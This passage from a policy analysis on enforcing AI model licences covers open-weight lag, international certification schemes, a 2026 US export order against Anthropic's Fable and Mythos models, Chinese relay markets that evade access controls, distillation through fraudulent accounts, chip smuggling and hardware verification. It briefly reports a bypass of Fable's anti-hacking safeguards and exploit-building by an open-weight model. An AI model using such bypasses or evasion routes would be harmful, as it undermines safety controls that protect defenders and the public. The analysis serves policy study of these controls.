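- In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for leading Chinese models, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
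- Epoch AI's October estimate for cybersecurity was six to seven months.
- *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

The gap between public and private test results suggests that some open-weight developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so the shortest estimates of the lag behind closed models probably overstate what open models can do in practice. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the lag would disappear in about a year. The trends are based on a small number of models and may not last that long, but an authority should still expect to revise its estimate of the lag often.

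The lag limits how much time a national licence can gain. The table assumes that a foreign developer works independently and will publish an equivalent model whatever the authority decides. It shows how many days the authority can keep the ability from the public if the lag is 64 days or 200 days. The 200-day figure is close to Epoch AI's cybersecurity estimate.

| Authority's decision | Days gained with a 64-day lag | Days gained with a 200-day lag |
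|---|---|---|
| Delay release by 30 days | 30 | 30 |
| Delay release by 60 days | 60 | 60 |
| Delay release by 90 days | 64 | 90 |
| Refuse release permanently | 64 | 200 |

With the shorter lag of 64 days, a permanent refusal gains no more time than a 90-day delay. After day 64, the refusal mainly keeps people from using a monitored service when they could get an unmonitored model instead. A 60-day wait would also leave the developer only four days on the market before an open-weight equivalent arrived, which gives it a strong reason to avoid the licence or lobby against it.

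A delay may gain more than this if the foreign developer learns from the closed model. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Moonshot distilled its model partly from Claude, probably largely from Fable, though distillation explains only part of the model's ability. A rival cannot distil a model it cannot access, so delaying the release could also delay the substitute. In the extreme case, the rival can begin only after the release, so each day of delay would postpone the substitute by a day and the limits in the table would not apply.

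The lag may also protect defenders less than its length suggests. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so even a weaker model may be able to exploit it before users install the fix.

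Some people take the short lag as an argument against any review. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, NDTV reported. This argument is fairly strong against long delays to models with only slightly better general abilities, but weaker against a 30-day review of hacking ability, because the lag in that ability is several times longer and defenders can use the month.

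### Certifying countries

One country cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights, but the developer's own government can. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving governments a reason to do so. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that enforced them. In one version, a certified country would have to license frontier models above a compute threshold (for example, 10^24 FLOP), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

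Each country's regulator would examine its own developers, which would give rival states fewer chances to learn trade secrets through international inspections. The organisation would not certify companies, but it could monitor them if a country without the necessary experts asked it to.

Members would enforce the standards by banning imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Aviation already has a similar system, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can ban the airlines of those that don't. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though Trager and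 colleagues acknowledge that the task force's effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

In the stronger version of the proposal, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. International agreements are often weakly enforced because punishing a violator is costly and each member would rather leave it to others. This version would apply the restrictions by default, so a member that wanted to spare a trading partner would have to persuade others to change the rules.

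Sanctions on a whole country could pressure open-weight developers whom a sales licence cannot influence. Moonshot may earn little in Europe, but Chinese car and electronics makers earn a lot there. They could lose those sales if their products contained AI from an uncertified country. That risk would give the Chinese government a reason to control what Moonshot publishes.

The ban's breadth is also its main practical problem. Companies now use AI to write so much software that a strict ban could affect a large share of trade, and a customs officer cannot tell which model wrote a program. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions could comply with world trade law if they effectively reduced risk and no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Banning imports of cars because their dashboards contain a harmless AI system might fail that test.

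The threat to withhold chips is weaker against China, which already cannot buy the best American ones. Certification might not give China access to them, because Trager and colleagues expect export to depend on other conditions too. Offering chips in return for certification would give China a better reason to join, but the United States would have to relax controls it imposed partly for military reasons.

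Partial membership is a further weakness. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key country left, others might follow, because access to the remaining markets would be worth less. They also consider a smaller club of friendly states, which could start sooner and share information more easily but would have less legitimacy elsewhere. A single capable developer outside the club could supply users everywhere by releasing open weights. An agreement among the United States, the EU and Japan, for example, would not cover the Chinese laboratories that publish the strongest open-weight models.

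Adding China would matter more than adding dozens of countries without a frontier developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out. If both governments licensed open-weight releases, the lag would depend on developers in other countries, and a government's refusal to license a model could keep a dangerous ability off the market for longer.

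Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in binding limits. According to Abiri, American officials argue that authoritarian rivals would ignore them, and China opposes any framework that might hold back its progress. Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would agree on milestones for the new organisation. The only binding commitment Abiri counts in the declaration from the first such summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, was to meet again.

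Even a successful agreement would leave out models that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, because the proposal covers only civilian AI. A government could therefore keep a model outside the rules by taking over its development. But Trager and colleagues note that the major powers share an interest in stopping smaller groups from using open-weight models to threaten them. An agreement to test these models for a few such dangers before publication would require less of each government than certification of its whole system of AI regulation would.

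## Controlling who can use a restricted model

Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, the provider of a hosted model can choose its users, so a licence can specify who may use the model. In June 2026 the US government tried to exclude people by nationality, and the provider ended up cutting off access for all users.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations doing defensive security work. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

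Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

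The United States now had a full licensing requirement for these two models, based on export control law rather than the voluntary order of 2 June.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider can often estimate where a customer is, but location did not determine whom the order covered. It applied to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle but not to an American in Paris. Even a passport would not have settled every case, because export rules treat lawful permanent residents like citizens.

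Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a company's internal tools, automated agents and code-management systems may send requests to a model without anyone logging in to Anthropic. To obey the order precisely, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone behind those requests, and many of its customers could not have provided that information.

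With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have asked business customers to certify which of their staff qualified. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality. An authority that wants to restrict a model to certain users should therefore choose a group that providers can already identify, or give providers time to build a way to identify it.

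### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, probably because its users were few and already known.

The shutdown probably didn't keep any dangerous ability from foreign users. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones could identify them too. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. David Sacks described a much more serious problem, saying that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the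 bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. As with Italy's block on ChatGPT, the order's lasting effect was on the developer.

The order also cut off lawful users. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada who are Canadian, sued the US and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential," according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The order was meant to protect against hackers, but for two weeks it also took Mythos away from people who were using it to find and fix flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts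 asked the government to lift the restrictions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Under U.S. export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received any technology.

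Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this would stretch the rules considerably, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The government could reply that users can distil the model by training another one on its answers. But the rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it with enough work. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a model's answers a controlled release.

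The Commerce Department itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress has also been considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's position more plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack could qualify. That argument supports controlling dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest, which was the point the two sides disputed.

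No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion sued on 23 June and dropped its case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The next provider to receive such a letter will have to comply at once or risk prosecution while it argues that the order is unlawful. That makes the power effective against a large American company, whatever its legal basis, but it does little about users who already hide their identity.

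### The market for Claude in China

Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, but many people there use them. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market with three layers. Suppliers provide accounts and the means to register and pay for them. Relay services, known in Chinese as transfer stations, use those accounts to serve customers. The customers include programmers, companies, students, professors and resellers.

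Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so if Anthropic closes one relay's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain and another relay can soon take its place. China also forbids AI services that have not completed its filing process, but Qian reports that small relays mostly go unpunished.

Anthropic has tightened its checks several times. It first asked for phone numbers, foreign payment cards and matching billing addresses. In September 2025 it barred companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Qian found that each new control had produced a trade in ways around it. Because of the identity check, sellers now needed real people's documents and faces as well as phone numbers.

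The best figures on the size of the market come from Team Cymru, a security company that analyses internet traffic. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and their total later passed 80,000. News reports have used both figures, which Markovic (2026) attributes to Team Cymru in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*.

Neither figure shows how many people use relays. One business may run many servers, and one server may serve a few customers or thousands. The servers also give access to American models other than Claude. One group of 304 relays in the United States received connections from more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong, which uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so pressure on a single host would achieve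 little.

### A low price and an uncertain product

Despite the ban, Qian found relays charging as little as a tenth of Anthropic's official price. Relays commonly charge one yuan (about 14 US cents) for usage that officially costs a dollar.

One reason is that relays get their accounts cheaply. Team Cymru found that account sellers exploit promotional offers and may also use stolen credentials. Qian says relays may also sell records of customers' conversations, for uses ranging from training models to targeted fraud. A relay can also charge for an expensive model while running a cheaper one.

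Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested for this last practice. They identified 17 relay services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers and examined three of the more popular ones in detail. These three offered 24 connections to named models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They sent each connection carefully chosen questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting.

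Eleven of the 24 connections failed the test, and three more gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the relays.

A fingerprint can support the conclusion that a relay swapped the model, but it cannot prove it. Zhang and colleagues did not test Claude, and they do not extend their findings to the other 14 services. Still, a customer cannot assume that a relay supplies the model it sells.

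For a regulator, a fake model is a partial success, since someone who wanted a dangerous capability has paid for a weaker one. But this protection works best against people who cannot tell the difference, such as a beginner who never notices the swap. Suppose 11 in 24 relay connections to a restricted model were fake, and a buyer could recognise a fake and try another relay. If the failures were independent, the chance of three fakes in a row would be (11/24)³, or about 10%, so a capable attacker would probably get the real model within a few attempts.

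### False accounts and distillation

Some relay customers want to copy the model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A programmer working with a coding assistant could easily send that many requests, so a limit on each account would have caught little. A provider has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of them asking similar questions. Anthropic reported that one network had managed more than 20,000 of the accounts, so there would have been a pattern to detect. Its figures measure how much the laboratories took, but not how much their models improved as a result.

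Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House, which issued a similar warning in April, misread the relay market by treating it as a tool of a few laboratories, when most of its customers just want to use a better model. Both views can be true, because a laboratory can hide its requests among ordinary customers' traffic. Tom's Hardware points out that a relay can also record the answers its customers pay for and sell them as training data, so a laboratory might not even need its own accounts.

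Investigators can rarely tell from traffic records alone what the traffic is for. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent 58 times as much data directly to Anthropic as they received from it. The researchers said this could fit large-scale automated querying, but they could not see the prompts or answers and did not confirm distillation. The ratio would also fit ordinary programming, where a coding assistant sends long files and gets back a few changed lines.

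### What access controls still achieve

Relays are a worrying form of displacement, because the user may get the original model rather than a weaker substitute. Even so, the controls force relay customers to accept risks. Their access can be cut off suddenly, and four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, so a cheated customer has nobody to sue. Anyone who uses a relay for programming also hands it their source code. These risks matter most to established companies with secrets to protect and least to criminals.

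The controls probably deter fewer casual users than a regulator would hope. In China, relays accept local payment methods and charge less than the official price, which has removed most of the trouble of getting around a block. Their customers include hobbyists and students. A provider could make relays more expensive by ending the promotions that supply them with cheap accounts, but honest new users would lose the discounts too.

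Using a model through an account also leaves traces that running a downloaded model does not. A provider can link accounts that behave alike, close them as a group and keep the records for investigators. Team Cymru has given the relay addresses it found to the affected companies. But the records often lead only as far as the relay, and the name on the account may belong to someone who sold their identity and has never used the model.

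The people whose identities are used to open these accounts are among those harmed most. Qian describes agents who travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people to complete identity checks in person. An earlier black market, built around the Worldcoin identity project, sold iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. People can't replace their face or iris the way they can replace a stolen password. If a relay customer uses the account for a crime, investigators may first go to the person whose identity document was used to open it.

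Stricter checks also affect users who have done nothing wrong. The identity-software company Okta reports that Anthropic built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, and later said it would remove it because it had developed other methods. Checking time zones draws attention to lawful customers in Japan or Singapore as well as relay users.

### Three ways to restrict users

An authority that wants to limit who can use a capability can require the provider to check users' identities, block certain requests from everyone, or admit only approved organisations.

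| Control | What it examines | Effect on relays | Lawful users most likely to lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The person who opens the account | Weak, because the relay's account has already passed | People without accepted documents |
| Capability limit | The request and the answer | Strong, because it applies whoever is asking | Security workers whose requests look dangerous |
| Trusted-user programme | The organisation that wants access | Fairly strong, because there are few accounts and each has a known owner | Small or foreign defenders outside the programme |

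Identity checks are the easiest control to write into a licence, but they produce many errors at scale. Anthropic has described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If a check wrongly rejected one honest user in 200, checking 100 million people would lock out 500,000 of them. Checking only the most suspicious 2% of accounts would reduce this to 10,000 at the same error rate. Anthropic checks users selectively in this way, which also means it collects fewer sensitive documents, but a relay can avoid the check if it doesn't look suspicious.

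Capability limits don't depend on knowing who the user is. When Fable's filters detect a potentially harmful hacking request, they block it and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, whether the request comes from a relay customer or anyone else. Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still can't reach the most dangerous abilities. By 30 June testers had found no technique that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities at once, although Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

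These filters do little against distillation, because a lab copying Claude's ordinary programming skill does not need to ask anything forbidden. They also inconvenience defenders, who often have to do the same things as attackers. A filter may be unable to distinguish a security team checking its own software for flaws from a hacker checking someone else's.

Trusted-user programmes deal with that problem by giving known defenders a version with fewer filters, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. They can also approve organisations instead of sorting individuals by nationality. Under the exemption of 26 June, foreign employees of organisations the government had approved could use the model too. Each organisation knows its staff far better than Anthropic could, and it has a reason to supervise them if it would lose access for misuse.

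The relay trade that Qian describes depends on accounts that almost anyone can open. A relay for Mythos 5 would need an account from one of the few approved organisations, and heavy use by outsiders would stand out. This advantage shrinks as a programme grows. A provider with 50 members can know a contact at each and ask about unusual activity, but with 50,000 it would have to rely on checking documents, and a dishonest contractor at any member could sell access.

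Each of the three controls works best on a different part of the service. A licence could require capability limits for all users, identity checks for customers who buy access in bulk, and a trusted-user programme for anyone who needs the blocked abilities. A relay that reached the public version would then matter less, because it could not pass on abilities its own account lacked.

Choosing members would still require rules. Anthropic first regained permission to supply Mythos 5 to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and had to keep negotiating over its other domestic and international partners. A small hospital or a foreign power company may need the model just as much but have no contacts in Washington. Published criteria would give them a way to qualify and make it harder for officials to favour some companies over others.

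## Using chips and cloud services as a second checkpoint

A developer that ignores a licensing rule still needs computing power to train its model, so an authority could require chip sellers and cloud companies to check that a customer has a licence before supplying a large amount of it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips as a promising place for such checks because, unlike data and algorithms, they can't be copied and passed on. A few companies also dominate the supply. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds machines that TSMC needs. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so checks on them would not affect most chip buyers.

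The number of chips a developer needs depends on the size of the training run and how long the developer can wait. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. The table assumes that a developer gets 40% of that in practice.

| Training compute | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Time needed with 750 H100s |
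|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,000 | 10.6 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 | 13 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 320 | 39 days |

The largest of these runs would be hard to hide. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.1 kilowatts of power capacity for each H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, 32,000 chips need about 35 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice. But a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3.5 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre.

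### How many chips smugglers moved

American export licensing is the best available test of a hardware checkpoint. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. These controls are probably harder to enforce than a checkpoint supporting a domestic model licence would be. Reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, so smugglers have to hide them only until they arrive, whereas an unlicensed American developer would have to hide its chips from its own government for as long as it used them.

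The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. First, it added up the alleged diversions in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling raised the estimate to about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added chips that buyers had imported without a dealer, which gave about 700,000.

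The two routes agree, which is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators had found 100,000 chips, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 125,000, and a rate of 10% would imply a million. Epoch AI's middle assumption of about 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

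Other evidence supports this general scale. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The government's decisions to approve chip sales matter as much as smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. That is almost twice the number of individual chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, the main chip covered by the policy.

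### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as part of a Chinese gaming firm, shows how slowly an authority can act on a suspicion. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Chips in storage or transit might explain part of the gap. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

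The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the two departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in a joint statement in November 2026, but they counted 17 defendants in six other smuggling investigations or related cases.

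The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia cut it off. By then the case had become a political scandal, and members of Congress were demanding action. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that a former White House official questioned whether the listing covered chips made outside the United States. The department insisted that it did.

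A chip maker can act much faster than a government because it doesn't need proof that would satisfy a court. An AI authority could therefore require suppliers to suspend a customer's large orders when chips go missing. The authority would also have to give the customer a quick way to appeal, since a company that can't buy from Nvidia has few alternatives.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies often had no need to smuggle chips, because they could lawfully rent them in other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes all such rentals.

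The United States moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule applies to chips bound for any foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China or certain other countries. An exporter that knows of such use needs a licence. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The first table shows that a customer just below this threshold would need more than a decade to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about 13 months to reach 10^25.

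The rule anticipates several ways around it:

- Data centres that pool their computing power count as one, so an operator cannot escape by dividing a large cluster between connected buildings.
- The rule covers a customer from another country that trains a model for a Chinese company, if the exporter has reason to know about it.
- A data centre needs permission if it starts renting its existing chips to Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it bought the chips for another purpose.
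- If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the authority presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports must list the product, quantity and destination, as well as the owners of the companies involved, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

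The main rule exempts computing power used only for recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a customer sees. This exemption could become a loophole because the same chips can train a language model, so somebody would have to check that a data centre's actual use matches its declared use.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain, since it departs from the Commerce Department's earlier advice on remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had backed the bill to extend export law to remote access, and that the bill has not passed. A model-licensing law that relied on cloud companies would be legally safer if it explicitly gave the authority power to regulate remote access.

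It is too early to measure the rule's effect. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

### What the controls cost Chinese developers

The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China.

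In 2025 the chip shortage seemed to hurt Chinese companies more in running models than in training them. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 rose to the top of global rankings but ran slowly, and that the company acknowledged complaints about its speed. Publishing the weights helped, because hosting companies elsewhere could run the model on chips that Moonshot could not buy. Chip controls may therefore encourage open-weight releases, which are the hardest kind to control through model licensing.

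The remote-access rule may affect training more. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The company has been looking for more chips to rent in Europe, where the rule also applies. Another developer, Z.AI, has delayed its next flagship model, but this is weak evidence about the effect of chip restrictions alone, because the delay is partly due to American companies getting better at preventing distillation.

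Four years of controls did not stop Chinese developers from building strong models, including the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a closed American model released about two months earlier. Nobody knows how much closer to American models they would have come with unlimited chips. The controls seem to have raised costs and caused delays, but these effects could fade if Chinese chips improve. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 a critical year for showing whether systems built on Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

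### Tools for finding unlicensed training

An authority could support a model licence with several tools, most of which need cooperation from companies that make, own or rent out chips.

| Tool | What it would catch | What it needs | Privacy or security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity checks and reports | A customer renting enough chips to train a large model without a licence | Records of each customer's owners and chip use | Reports reveal companies' plans |
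| Chip registry | Chips that disappear or change hands secretly | A record of every sale, and inspections | A list of valuable sites that thieves or saboteurs could use |
| Location check | Chips that someone has moved abroad | A secret key in each chip and trusted servers nearby | Owners must disclose where their computers are |
| Reports from the chip | A run larger than the developer declared | Secure meters inside the chip | Reports could leak trade secrets |
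| Renewable chip licence | Use by an owner without permission | New chips that resist tampering | Whoever controls the licences could shut down computers |

Cloud checks are the quickest to introduce, because providers already count chip use to bill their customers. A provider would identify the customer and its ultimate owner, then add up the computing power that all of the owner's accounts used. If the total exceeded a threshold, the provider would ask for a model licence and report the customer to the authority.

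The authority would then have to combine reports from different providers. Otherwise, a developer could rent 700 chips from each of five companies, and none of them would see anything unusual. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs a scheme like this just to know how Chinese companies are using its chips. Cloud checks would miss developers that own their data centres. Also, a provider usually knows how many chips a customer uses, but not what they are for. Asking providers to inspect the work would give them access to their customers' secrets, so an authority should probably limit routine reports to ownership, quantity and time.

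A registry would cover chips that a developer owns. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and buyer, later owners would report any sale, and inspectors would check the chips in person. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were missing, an inspector who picked ten serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing.

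But a printed serial number is easy to fake. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 cited an investigation into smugglers who learned of a coming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and attached them to other machines. To prevent this, inspectors could arrive without notice or verify each chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it.

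A location check can use the same kind of key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could use this to confirm that a chip was not in mainland China. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a smuggler could make a distant chip look close only by extracting its key and putting it in a machine near the server.

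Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Such checks would not catch remote use, since a chip in Malaysia has the same location no matter who is renting it.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe chips that report how much computing a training run used, or that encrypt their connections so that only an approved number can work together. These features would be most directly relevant to a model licence, because an authority could check a developer's compute figure without seeing its code or weights. A limit on connections would stop anyone from joining thousands of chips without permission, without restricting small users.

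The most forceful option is a chip that stops working without a current licence, which the paper calls offline licensing. A simple version would work as follows:

1. The authority issues a digital licence for a particular chip and signs it with its own secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature and starts a secure meter, which counts time or operations.
3. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner loads a new licence.
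4. A counter that can only move forward prevents the owner from loading an old licence again.

The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection, so it could work in a sealed data centre. If a developer trained without a model licence, the authority could refuse to renew the licences on its chips. Smuggled chips would also stop working after a few months.

The chip's owner has physical access to it and a strong reason to break the mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the protection might have to withstand attacks by states. The authority's signing key would also be an extremely valuable target. A thief could use it to license any chip, and a hostile government or a careless official could stop hospitals and banks from running their software. Foreign buyers might turn to Chinese chips to avoid that risk. Splitting the key between several institutions would make theft and misuse harder,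 but it would also slow renewals.

Such a scheme would not cover existing chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would supply 40% of the computing power after one year and 16% after two. That 16% could still be enough for hundreds of large training runs.

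### Training that stays below the threshold

An authority that watched only the best-known laboratories would miss most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers had less than half of global AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs recommender systems or serves cloud customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. The leading laboratories' share is likely to grow, which would make them easier to watch, but others would still have their existing chips.

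A developer can also spread its training over many sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets groups of chips work separately and combine their results only once every few hundred steps.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and the sites must exchange two bytes for each one. Each exchange is then 200 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If each training step takes ten seconds, exchanging after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time. Exchanging after every 500 steps would add only about 3% to the training time.

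In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on chips in several countries. The run used roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so it is limited evidence about frontier training. Reinforcement learning is easier to split across locations, because separate copies of the model do much of the work by attempting practice tasks.

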